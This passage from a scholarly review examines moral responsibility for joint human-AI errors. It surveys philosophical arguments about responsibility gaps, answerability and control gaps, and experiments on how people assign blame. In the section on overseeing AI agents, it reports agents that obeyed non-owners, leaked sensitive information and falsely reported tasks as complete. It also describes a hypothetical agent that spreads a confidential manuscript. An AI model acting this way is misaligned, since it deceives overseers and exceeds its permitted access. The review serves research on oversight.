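| Chockler and Halpern's blame | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| ResQu average for an ideal inspector | 12% | 12% |
| Her share of the information | 0% | 64% |
| Reasonableness of passing the item | 100% | 28% |

Zimmerman and Kaiserman offer no numbers, but both could hold her far more responsible in the second version, because she had good reason to suspect a defect. The Shapley value, the responsibility score and the ResQu average don't reflect this difference. The low ResQu average could lead a court to excuse her wrongly for the one item on which her own evidence mattered. The blame score and the last two measures separate the cases, but their exact figures deserve little weight. If every point in the factory's scoring were worth ten,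 the same decision would drop from 28 percent reasonable to almost zero.

The measures of information and reasonableness also don't account for a failure to look, which matters for Tempe. An inspector who never looked at the item would have only the machine's output to go on, so she would get the scores in the first column, which give her no share of the information and rate her decision as entirely reasonable. Chockler and Halpern's blame score can avoid this if we calculate it from what she should have known. If a glance would have shown her the suspicious length, her blame rises from 0.09 to 0.66. The calculation for Vasquez should also start from what she would have seen through the windscreen if she had been looking.

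## Whether a responsibility gap remains

The Tempe crash probably leaves no responsibility gap, because Vasquez and people at Uber each seem to have had enough control and knowledge to deserve some blame. A gap is more likely in the case of the radiologist who trusted an AI with a better record than his own and ordered no biopsy for a patient who had cancer. Suppose he had plenty of time, the developers had tested the system thoroughly, and the hospital had checked it on its own patients. The system misread one unusual tumour, and the radiologist's suspicion was too weak to justify overruling it.

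The argument that this death leaves a responsibility gap has five premises:

1. The overseer had no suitable control over the machine's error, or could not have known about it.
2. The makers and the employing organisation could not have foreseen it.
3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible.
4. Nobody is morally responsible for a harm without meeting the control and epistemic conditions.
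5. Somebody ought to be morally responsible for this harm.

If there are no other candidates, the first four premises imply that nobody is responsible. The fifth makes this a gap, because without it the death could be an accident, like one caused by lightning. Matthias's original argument was about machines without an overseer, so it did not need the first premise. Anyone who uses the argument has to check the first two premises in each case, while the other three are general claims.

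### Whether everyone lacked control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue in *Artificial agents* (2024) that philosophers often accept the first two premises too quickly. They distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what an organisation does, from enablers, such as designers, managers and regulators, who make that work possible. In one of their examples, the safety officers and managers of an industrial plant fail to put crucial safeguards in place, and a mechanical failure injures a worker. The operators have an excuse, but it traces to the failure of the safety officers and managers, who are indirectly to blame.

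This makes the first two premises hard to satisfy together, because an overseer's excuse often comes from somebody else's decision. The welfare officer's 30-second limit excuses her but counts against whoever set it. The radiologist's excuse, by contrast, is the machine's good record, and nobody wronged the patient by giving the radiologist such a machine. If joint errors ever leave real gaps, they are most likely to do so where the machine is very reliable and the overseer was right to trust it. As machines improve, such cases should make up a larger share of the remaining joint errors.

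Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that people also cannot escape blame by creating a responsibility gap on purpose, because anyone who acts with that aim is indirectly to blame for the result. They are replying to Pettit, who feared that people might do this by setting up a company.

Few philosophers dispute the third premise directly. Daniel Tigard comes close in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), which argues that the practice of moral responsibility is flexible enough to include new technological entities. People can already respond to a harmful machine by correcting, restricting or withdrawing it, much as they respond to a colleague they no longer trust. But if the developers retrained the radiologist's system, the patient's family would still have no explanation or apology from anyone who understood their loss.

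### Answering without fault

The fourth premise is the one that Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), denies. He accepts that blame requires fault, but argues that answerability does not. On his account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she satisfies two clauses:

- **Causation clause:** she caused the harm or contributed to it.
- **Obligation clause:** she already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

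Neither clause mentions fault, so Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. The word "strict" comes from strict liability in law, which doesn't depend on what the person knew or intended. A strictly answerable person owes only an answer and can still avoid blame by showing that she took due care.

Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe "agent-regret", the particular sorrow of being the one who did it, but Kiener uses it to argue about responsibility. The driver caused the child's death and, like all drivers, had an obligation to guard against collisions, so the parents can ask him what happened and what precautions he took. His answer may be little more than "I did my best, but I failed." He owes it to them even if they already know he drove carefully, because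 they are entitled to hear it from him.

To explain why, Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's point that a reason does not "evaporate" when someone fails to act on it. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today but can't, he should take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise. He should do this next best thing even if he was justified in staying at home. Kiener applies this to the lorry driver. Dismissing the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would be callous, and it would wrong the parents a second time by showing disregard for their loss. Answering their questions is central to avoiding that.

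The most doubtful part of the argument is the move from the beach case to the driving case. The father did not do what he had reason to do, but the driver took every reasonable precaution. If the driver's only obligation was to take precautions, he left nothing undone and Gardner's point doesn't apply. Kiener acknowledges the difference and relies instead on the mismatch between the purpose of the precautions and the outcome. That seems fair, since the point of driving carefully is to avoid hitting people.

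He offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but does not claim to have proved it. The parents can demand that the driver justify his conduct, which they could not demand of a passer-by who saw the accident. This counts against the rival explanation that the driver owes them the same ordinary kindness a passer-by would.

David Shoemaker, a leading theorist of answerability, disagrees. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the driver has no decision to regret and no policy to revise. Shoemaker also argues that people must have had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and they have no such opportunity when nobody could have foreseen the harm. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) repeats Kiener's reply that there are two kinds of opportunity. The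 driver had no chance to react at that moment, but he had many earlier chances to guard against collisions, for example by checking his brakes. The radiologist could not have known about this tumour, but he could have learned beforehand which kinds of tumour the system tended to miss.

Kiener's condition does not settle every case. He sets aside omissions, so it is unclear whether the causation clause covers an overseer on the loop who fails to brake. The obligation clause covers only the kinds of harm that someone has a duty to guard against, such as collisions for drivers and missed diagnoses for doctors. If a machine did some other kind of harm, the condition would not show that anyone was answerable.

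### Too many people to ask

Kiener then applies the two clauses to a self-driving car. Carol, an engineer, designed its software to speed up on clear roads, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against crashes, so both are answerable.

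The same reasoning covers testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and executives. A small contribution may weaken a person's obligation to answer, or mean that others should be asked first, but it doesn't remove the obligation. People whose contribution never took effect are exempt. If Dan's settings made the car speed up, Carol doesn't have to answer for a faulty backup system that would have done the same a moment later.

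Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. He thinks this abundance brings its own dilemma, because demanding answers from everyone is impractical and singling out a few people is unjust.

The patient's family might object that they want more than an answer. Kiener replies that a gap exists only when some kind of responsibility is both missing and needed. He doubts that blame is still needed once everyone involved has given an honest account, though he allows it if the answers reveal a fault. This is convincing when everyone took proper care, because a critic would have to explain why people who did nothing wrong deserve blame.

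The reply is less convincing as a general claim that good practices of answering for harm would make blame largely unnecessary. A company that expects only to be asked for an explanation can prepare one in advance. The prospect of blame gives it more reason to prevent the harm.

Another objection is that if twenty people are answerable, each can blame the other nineteen, much as the companies and the police chief in Detroit all blamed the officers. Kiener rejects the fixed-total view, so on his account naming another contributor does not reduce one's own duty to explain. Baum and colleagues add that the remaining problem is deciding in what order to question people, which is easier than finding a responsible person where none exists.

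That is true if somebody has the power to investigate. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could examine the conduct of Uber, its operator and the state of Arizona together, and in its report it answered many questions that Herzberg's family could hardly have pursued alone. A person who is wrongly refused a loan has no such investigator. The bank may refer her to the credit agency, and the agency may refer her back. In that case, having many answerable people is not much better for her than a responsibility gap.

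### Taking responsibility by choice

Letting someone volunteer for blame is one way to avoid singling people out unfairly. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a military commander should accept blame in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as a condition of holding the post. Kiener objects that accepting blame can't make the commander blameworthy. If she did nothing wrong, her declaration doesn't make blame fitting, just as announcing that she deserves hatred wouldn't make hatred fitting. If she did do something wrong, she is to blame whether or not she volunteered.

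Kiener thinks that people can instead take on answerability, either before or after the harm. He compares this to making a promise. The person who receives a promise has some control over what the other must do, because she can insist on it or release him. Kiener argues that people harmed by a machine have a similar interest in being owed an explanation and in deciding for themselves when to let the matter rest. They have no such control if they receive an explanation only as a favour. The person who takes on answerability must have been involved in building or using the system, since a stranger who claimed responsibility would seem to be insulting the victims or distracting attention from someone else.

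When Kiener first defended this idea, he assumed for the sake of argument that gaps exist, so the declaration had to create responsibility where there was none. Critics object that nobody can do so just by declaring it. Strict answerability gives him a better account of what the declaration does. Suppose the medical director of the radiologist's hospital was already answerable, along with many others. By stepping forward, she makes it fair for the family to direct their questions to her.

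Nobody has to volunteer, but Kiener suggests that accepting answerability could be a condition of certain roles. That seems reasonable for a medical director. But the welfare office could put the same condition in its officers' contracts, and they would have agreed in advance to be moral crumple zones. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* (2025) proposes a rule that might prevent this. Where nobody seems responsible, it would assign responsibility mainly to people who had control at an earlier stage and expected to benefit personally. In the welfare office's case, the software company's executives would be held responsible before the officer. However, assigning a burden fairly does not show that the people who bear it were responsible for the harm.

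### Whether a gap would be bad

The remaining premise is that somebody ought to be responsible. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say when these gaps occur and why they matter. He considers two worries, that gaps have bad consequences and that they make it impossible to fight wars justly, and finds neither convincing. The first worry is easy to exaggerate, because a legal duty to compensate victims can give a company reason to take care even when nobody deserves blame.

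People often support the premise by imagining a human in the machine's place, as Sparrow does when he compares his autonomous aircraft with a human pilot. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this the "anthropomorphic mistake". They argue that if a machine can't respond to moral reasons, a young child is a better comparison than an adult, and nobody thinks something has gone wrong when a young child escapes blame. But when a young child does serious harm, people usually ask who was supposed to be watching. The comparison therefore weakens the case for blaming someone in the machine's place, but supports demanding answers from its overseer and her employer.

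Some philosophers go further and welcome certain gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher considers choices in which every option sacrifices something important. Suppose two patients need the last ventilator in a hospital. Whichever one the doctor chooses, the other's death may trouble her for years. People sometimes cope with such choices by pretending they are not tragic, or by passing them to someone else, who then bears the burden. Danaher argues that handing the choice to a machine could burden people less, but only if they accept that nobody is responsible for it in the usual way.

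This benefit depends on having no human overseer. If the hospital made a doctor approve the machine's choice, she would bear the burden again without having made the decision herself. Danaher's argument also applies only to tragic choices, where no option is clearly right. It therefore doesn't cover most errors in a welfare office, where the claimant either was entitled to the money or was not.

In *The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring argue that it can be bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing, even if she never feels guilty about it. They take this as some reason to automate decisions that carry a high risk of wrongdoing. Their argument does not rely on tragic choices.

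The reason is probably weak. In the hiring example, Herbert's ignorance spared him responsibility for discrimination, but it left April with nobody to demand an apology from. Her interests surely matter more than his moral record. The argument is stronger against overseers who protect no one. If Cigna's doctors signed denials without reading them, as ProPublica reported, they became responsible for wrongs that their signatures did nothing to prevent.

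### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that the whole idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define one as a case in which a machine or an organisation does something for which blame is fitting, although nobody can blame any human being for it. They then argue as follows. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and there is no gap. (This assumes that the machine or organisation can't take the blame itself.)

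The argument works against that definition, but the claim that somebody ought to be responsible can have a weaker meaning. A doctor might say there ought to be a cure for a disease, meaning that the lack of one is bad, without implying that anyone can cure it now. Similarly, April might mean only that it is bad that she has nobody to hold responsible. This claim is coherent, but she would still have to answer Königs's question about why it is bad.

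She might also mean that the company should have arranged for someone to be responsible. In that case, the company could have done so, and she can blame it for failing to. The apparent gap is then an ordinary failure by an employer.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap occurs when it is difficult to identify who is to blame, a problem that better records might solve. A control misalignment is a faulty distribution of control. One example seems to be an employer that expects an officer to stop errors but leaves the power to slow the work with a manager who never sees a claim.

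Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) had already suggested in *The risks of autonomous machines* that the real problem is what they call a control gap, which a machine has when its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. A driverless car may not understand why a pedestrian's life matters, but it should behave as though it did. They measure this shortfall by risk, so a machine has a control gap if it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for a machine of its kind.

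*Artificial agents* illustrates this with two drivers. One is drunk, and endangers others to an unacceptable degree whether or not he hits anyone. The other is sober and careful but has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. Her accident falls within the range of risk that people accept from drivers, so she is not to blame. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines, because people forgive some weaknesses in human drivers that engineers need not build into a car.

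A control gap can exist for months without hurting anyone. Uber's software had the same flaws on every uneventful evening before the crash. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that enablers have a duty to close such gaps. They describe four ways of doing so:

- **Moral agency:** making the machine itself able to respond to moral reasons.
- **Meaningful human control:** giving operators the understanding and the means to correct it.
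- **Safety engineering:** adding barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage, as Volvo's automatic braking might have done in Tempe.
- **Social control:** restricting where and how people may use the machine, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

This is more useful to a safety engineer than a debate about blame after a death. It also explains why an overseer is only one possible remedy, and sometimes a poor one. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are too quick to say that a control gap in a machine will be due to a failure by its enablers. Suppose careful tests suggest that a system is safe, but it turns out to be dangerous in a way no reasonable test would have revealed. The risk was unacceptable, yet the enablers seem to have an excuse, which leaves the original puzzle unsolved.

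The idea also offers little to people harmed by a machine whose risk was acceptable. The radiologist's system may have had no control gap. In that case, his patient's family would learn that the death fell within the permitted range. That answer might be correct but is hardly adequate, whereas Kiener's account gives the family someone to question.

### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent may take so many small actions that no overseer can check them all. Baum and colleagues, who combine strict answerability with the idea of closing control gaps, give the example of a secretary agent. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, and arranges or declines meetings for the leader of a research group, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved each one, she would lose most of the agent's benefit, but if she looked only at overall patterns from time to time, she would find some problems too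 late.

The agent can do harm through actions that each look reasonable. Over a week, it declines several meetings on a researcher's behalf because the slot is taken or the topic seems minor. Most of the refusals go to students she is supposed to supervise, because they tend to ask at short notice. It also forwards an unpublished manuscript whenever a correspondent seems to need it, and after half a dozen messages, the confidential work has spread more widely than she would have allowed. An overseer who checked these actions one at a time might approve them all.

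Baum and colleagues propose that she do much of her oversight before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh when no rule applies, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards, she checks the record for patterns and revises the agenda. Much of the agenda comes from her roles, since a supervisor owes her students time and a member of a university must follow its confidentiality rules. She can't list everything in advance, and she may not realize that she cares about a rule until she sees the agent break it.

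This changes what she has to answer for. Baum and colleagues ask whether her agenda was adequate to her role, and whether she inspected and revised it as carefully as the risks required. She didn't know about each message and could not control it, so a theory that required such knowledge and control would find gaps everywhere. A neglected student can demand an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent declined a particular meeting. The leader might justify the pattern by showing that the other commitments were more urgent, or admit that the agenda was flawed but show that she could not reasonably have noticed the flaw. If she can do neither, she is open to blame. If her agenda and inspections were sound and the agent did harm anyway, she is, like the lorry driver, answerable but not blameworthy.

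They list four kinds of failure, which point to different people. The examples here apply them to the students' meetings.

| Failure | Example | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The leader never tells the agent that supervision matters more than routine meetings | The leader |
| Translation | She says so, but the system has no way to pass the priority on in a form the agent can use | The provider |
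| Compliance | The agent receives the priority and acts against it | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody notices that most of the refusals went to students | The leader if she didn't look; the provider if the record was unreadable |

Several failures can occur together, and the leader and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues leave aside groups of agents that negotiate with one another and agents that answer to several people. In both cases, it would be harder to say whose agenda had failed.

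They concede that an agenda and a schedule of inspections can become paperwork that satisfies regulators without changing anything. The work is also demanding, and a leader without enough time or suitable tools will fail at it even if the system is well designed. An employer could repeat the welfare office's mistake by giving one officer the records of a hundred agents to inspect on a Friday afternoon.

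The agents may not be ready for this kind of oversight. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 assessment by Kilov and colleagues, in which language models handled neat ethical examples well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details from distracting material. A busy inbox is full of such material, though newer models may cope better. Baum and colleagues also cite *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which Shapira and colleagues tried to make working agents fail. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and reported tasks as complete when they were not. False reports are particularly damaging here because a leader who relies on them will inspect a record of actions the agents never took.

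Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should not deploy high-risk agents until overseers can express their reasons to the agents, read what the agents did and correct them reliably. They regard the decision to deploy as part of the overseer's obligation. A leader who deploys an agent knowing she can't inspect its work therefore can't excuse herself later by saying she didn't know what it was doing.

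## Whom people blame after a joint error

People may put most of the blame on an overseer who deserves little of it. Before federal investigators published any findings on the Tempe crash, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and she did not rule out charges against Vasquez. Researchers have run many experiments on whether people generally react this way, and the results vary.

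### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone intending it.

Elish drew the idea largely from two accidents that predate today's AI. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, maintenance workers accidentally cut off water to the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. Nothing in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, which the system had correctly started. Over a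 third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe the workers were trying to fix, and had kept the reactor running. Yet within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected the sensor reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. News reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to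 replace the sensors.

In both accidents, people made the final decisions while relying on misleading instruments, as many overseers do when they miss a machine's error. Neither accident was a joint error in the strict sense, because the operators at Three Mile Island wrongly overrode the automation, and the autopilot on Flight 447 disengaged instead of making a bad decision.

Elish contrasts these accidents with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not tell that anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one. By then investigators had traced them to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents, when the technology has worked as designed and an operator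 was visibly in a position to act. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the idea to hospitals, where a nurse may get the blame for not catching a medical chatbot's dangerous advice.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they aren't evidence of how common crumple zones are. The definition also contains a moral judgment, that people *mis*attribute responsibility to someone with limited control. Identifying a crumple zone therefore requires showing that people blame the operator and that the operator had too little control to deserve it. Most experiments test only whether people blame the operator.

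### A car with two drivers

The best-known of these experiments are five studies by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), published as *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a backup driver, whose job is to monitor the main driver and step in after an error. Either driver can be a human or a machine.

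The stories contain two kinds of error. In a "missed intervention", the main driver stays on course towards the pedestrian and the backup fails to swerve. This is a joint error if the main driver is a machine and the backup is human. In a "bad intervention", the main driver is on a safe course and the backup swerves into the pedestrian. This is a wrong override if a human backup overrides a machine. In the first three studies, participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, on separate 100-point scales, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

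After a bad intervention in Study 1, the driver who had made the mistake scored about 64 points higher than the one who hadn't. Whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

After a missed intervention, when both had made a mistake, humans received blame scores about 17 points higher than machines. Participants also blamed the machine less if it shared the car with a person. A machine as main driver scored 57.2 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it did the same thing in both stories. Awad and colleagues infer that the human's presence reduced the blame on the machine. But in the car with two machines, machines made both mistakes, so participants may reasonably have judged that car's technology more harshly.

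Having the last chance to prevent the death made little difference to a driver's score. Across the five studies, the backup's average score ranged from about seven points below the main driver's to about two points above it. These participants did not seem to think that acting last makes an overseer especially responsible, though philosophers may think so.

### Why the gap shrank

The gap between humans and machines after a missed intervention varied greatly between the studies.

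| Study | People | Source of participants | What they read | Extra points for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (September 2017) | 786 | Mechanical Turk | Plain description | 16.9 |
| 2 (May 2017) | 382 | Mechanical Turk | Plain description | 17.5 |
| 3 (November 2016) | 389 | Mechanical Turk | Dilemma between one death and five | 3.6 |
| 4 (January 2019) | 375 | Mechanical Turk | Mock news report | 10.7 |
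| 5 (March 2019) | 2,000 | Representative US sample | Mock news report | 2.6 |

(Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The figure for Study 1 includes cars with two human or two machine drivers, while the others cover only cars that a human and a machine shared.)

Study 3 differs from the rest because its drivers had to choose between hitting five pedestrians and swerving into one. It is debatable whether refusing to swerve is a mistake in that situation, and participants gave everyone much lower scores.

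In Study 4, the stories looked like newspaper articles, participants rated only blame and not causation, and the Tempe crash had happened since Study 1. Any of these differences could have narrowed the gap.

The only planned change between Study 4 and Study 5 was who took part. The gap fell from 10.7 points to 2.6, which is too large a drop to put down to chance, and most of it came from participants blaming machines more. The people in Study 5 had a median age of 49, compared with 32 or 33 in the first two studies, and fewer of them had degrees. Nobody has established which difference between the samples explains the drop.

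Awad and colleagues present Study 5 as a replication, and it does replicate the direction of the effect. But the size of the effect matters more for predicting how the American public would react, and Study 5 gives the best estimate of it, a very small gap of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. Its representative sample also never rated a car without a human driver, so the study can't show whether a human's presence lowers the machine's blame among the wider public.

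### Machines alone and beside people

People often blame machines more than humans for the same mistakes. The first study of *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* found this among 198 participants who read about crashes with a single driver, human or machine. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* found the same in five of its six crash scenarios. If people blame machines more when the machines drive alone but slightly less when they share control, this may be because people expect the human to supervise.

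*Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, provides some support for this explanation. They studied accidents in driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine acted independently, with neither supervising the other. In the first two of their three studies, which had 628 participants in total, people blamed whoever had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the human or the machine.

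People's judgments of causation also depend on who chose the goal and who chose how to achieve it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants considered the AI the greater cause if a human had set the goal and the AI had chosen the means. If the human had chosen both, they considered the human the greater cause. But when the researchers swapped the roles, participants rated the human as more causal than an AI that had performed the same action. They also regarded the AI's developer as a major cause, which lowered their ratings of the human. A news report that omits the developer may therefore make the overseer seem a greater cause of the error than she was.

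### Control in name only

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, compared autonomous machines that had a manual mode with similar machines that had none. Observers blamed the human more for the machine's mistakes if there was a manual mode, even when that person lacked the time or ability to use it.

Dinerstein (2024), in *The Illusion of Control*, describes the experiments in more detail. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car in 2035 that was safer than human drivers but swerved into traffic and badly hurt two people. Half of them learned that the car had a manual mode and that its owner had chosen the autonomous one. They condemned the owner more than the other half, on 7-point scales for responsibility, anger and deserved punishment. The researchers found the same pattern for a surgical robot that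 cut an artery, an AI that misread a tumour and a program that lost a widow's savings. In another experiment, with 454 Americans, a manual mode increased blame even when participants knew that the AI was less likely than a human to make mistakes.

The owner's earlier decision to let the car drive could justify the extra blame only if it was a bad decision, and it is hardly reckless to let a better driver take over. The extra blame therefore looks undeserved, which makes this finding some of the best experimental evidence for Elish's idea.

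The manual mode shifted only part of the responsibility, however, and participants still held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the human in every scenario. This seems to conflict with Awad and colleagues' finding that people blame the human more. The difference may be that Awad's backup driver had a duty to monitor the car, while the car owner in the Norwegian study did not. Liability for damages also differs from blame, and people may think a company should pay simply because it can afford to.

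Another experiment varied the driver's ability to respond. In it, 250 people with driving licences read about a partially automated car that suddenly asked its driver to take over and then crashed. In some versions the driver was paying attention. In others she had been distracted for seconds or minutes by the entertainment system or her own thoughts. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to take control, but they rated her about 10 points more responsible than an attentive driver on a 100-point scale, and did not shift any responsibility to the car or its manufacturer. They judged her about as harshly for letting her mind wander as for using the entertainment system.

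The researchers deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included causes, legal duties and roles. A driver whose mind wandered contributed to the crash and owes an explanation, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that participants thought her blameworthy. If the scores measured only blame, it would be hard to justify giving her the same score as a driver who used a screen. Using a screen is a choice, but Mackworth found that attention fades during long monitoring whether or not a person wants it to. The few participants who mentioned such human limits assigned the driver less responsibility.

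### Radiologists and mock juries

Medical studies have directly compared joint errors with wrong overrides. In one, mock jurors decided whether to side with a patient suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a scan. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports the results.

| What the AI did | Jurors who sided with the patient |
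|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors knew that 1% of its all-clear results were wrong | 34.0% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

A joint error alone gave the radiologist little protection, since the difference between 56.3 and 50 percent could easily be due to chance. Contradicting a correct AI was much more damaging. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein, one of the researchers, says that radiologists may face an "AI penalty" if they miss something the AI detected.

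Some of this penalty is reasonable, because the radiologist dismissed a specific warning. But if most of the AI's warnings are false alarms, dismissing one is much easier to understand, as it was for the guards at the Melbourne stadium. The 1 percent figure seems to have helped the radiologist for a similar reason, since it suggests that trusting the AI was sensible and perhaps that the bleed was hard to see.

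The follow-up study *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame. Its 282 participants read about a patient who received a blood thinner after a radiologist wrongly ruled out a bleed that the AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were almost 50 percent more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than if they had read it twice.

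The patient suffered irreversible brain damage with or without the second reading. But the second reading is evidence of care, and careful people deserve less blame for the same mistake. The danger is that hospitals may adopt a second reading for its effect on juries, since a radiologist who glances at each scan twice to satisfy a protocol is no more careful than one who studies it properly once.

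### How overseers judge themselves

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports four studies with 1,801 participants, which found that people were reluctant to blame the machine even when their own reputation was at stake. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank whose loan decisions had gone wrong, for example by discriminating against applicants. The story did not show which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more for the human employee and less for the teammate.

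Participants gave the employee 7 to 14 more points when the teammate was an AI than when it was a human (d = 0.24 to 0.71, a small to fairly large effect). This held even when participants imagined being the employee. In the fourth study, those participants gave themselves 55.6 points with an AI teammate and 45.3 with a human one. Participants who judged somebody else gave that employee 64.1 points with an AI teammate and 55.1 with a human one.

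This seems to be partly because people see an AI as having less freedom to decide. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Meier and colleagues found instead that people treat humans and machines alike. The results may differ because their stories made clear who had broken a norm, while participants in the bank studies had to guess and may have assumed that the person could have overruled the AI.

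Faas and colleagues had participants oversee a delivery drone in a simulation, rather than imagine a mistake at a bank, and then asked how responsible they felt. Participants had between one and six actions to choose from. The last of the ten situations ended in a crash whatever they chose, so everyone experienced a failure before answering.

Participants with only one option felt less responsible than those with two or six, who felt about equally responsible. Those with one option also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about what was happening. The number of options made no difference to how responsible participants considered the developer. The results for the drone's AI are less clear, because the paper's summary reports no change but its detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

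In that last situation, none of the options could have saved the drone. Participants with a choice still felt more responsible than those without one, so the feeling seems to depend on having options and not on whether any of them would work. Arnestad and colleagues found something similar in observers, who blamed people for not using a manual mode that could not have helped.

This gives designers a way to make overseers feel responsible without giving them real control. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that oversight based on them should not satisfy the law. If a company disabled every action except two useless ones, an overseer could feel responsible for a crash she could not have prevented. However, the group with one option made the best decisions, so a weaker sense of responsibility does not always mean worse oversight.

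### Reactions, deserved blame and verdicts

Blame ratings are evidence of how the public may react to an accident, and those reactions affect an operator's reputation and the pressure on governments to regulate. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient towards carmakers after joint errors, and suggest that federal safety rules may have to make up for it. Their co-author Iyad Rahwan says in *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the research, that the public "and perhaps the courts" would tend to absolve the technology. A gap of 2.6 points in the representative sample is a weak reason for federal safety rules, though there may be good reasons for them.

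Ratings are much weaker evidence of who deserves blame. Most philosophers think that a car can't be blameworthy, so blaming the human more isn't necessarily a bias. On their view, it is stranger that participants gave the machine 57 out of 100. Participants may have used the car as a stand-in for its maker, since they rated the two similarly. Whether the human deserved a high score depends on facts missing from the stories, such as how much warning the backup driver had and how long she had been watching.

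The form of the question can also change the answer. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes research in which people blamed a company less when they saw its AI as more like a human, but only if they had to divide the blame among the parties rather than rate each one separately. We therefore can't tell from the slider in the bank studies whether participants thought the AI's fault reduced the person's or were merely following the instructions.

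American jurors sometimes have to divide fault, but they can't assign any to an AI, because it is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* tested where jurors put that fault instead. Its 199 mock jurors each judged two cases of accidental harm, such as a scam in which criminals used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. At first, 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI. When told they couldn't, they had to reassign it. In 27 to 73 percent of these cases, depending on how one counts, they moved it to the victim or the person using the AI instead of the company that had deployed it.

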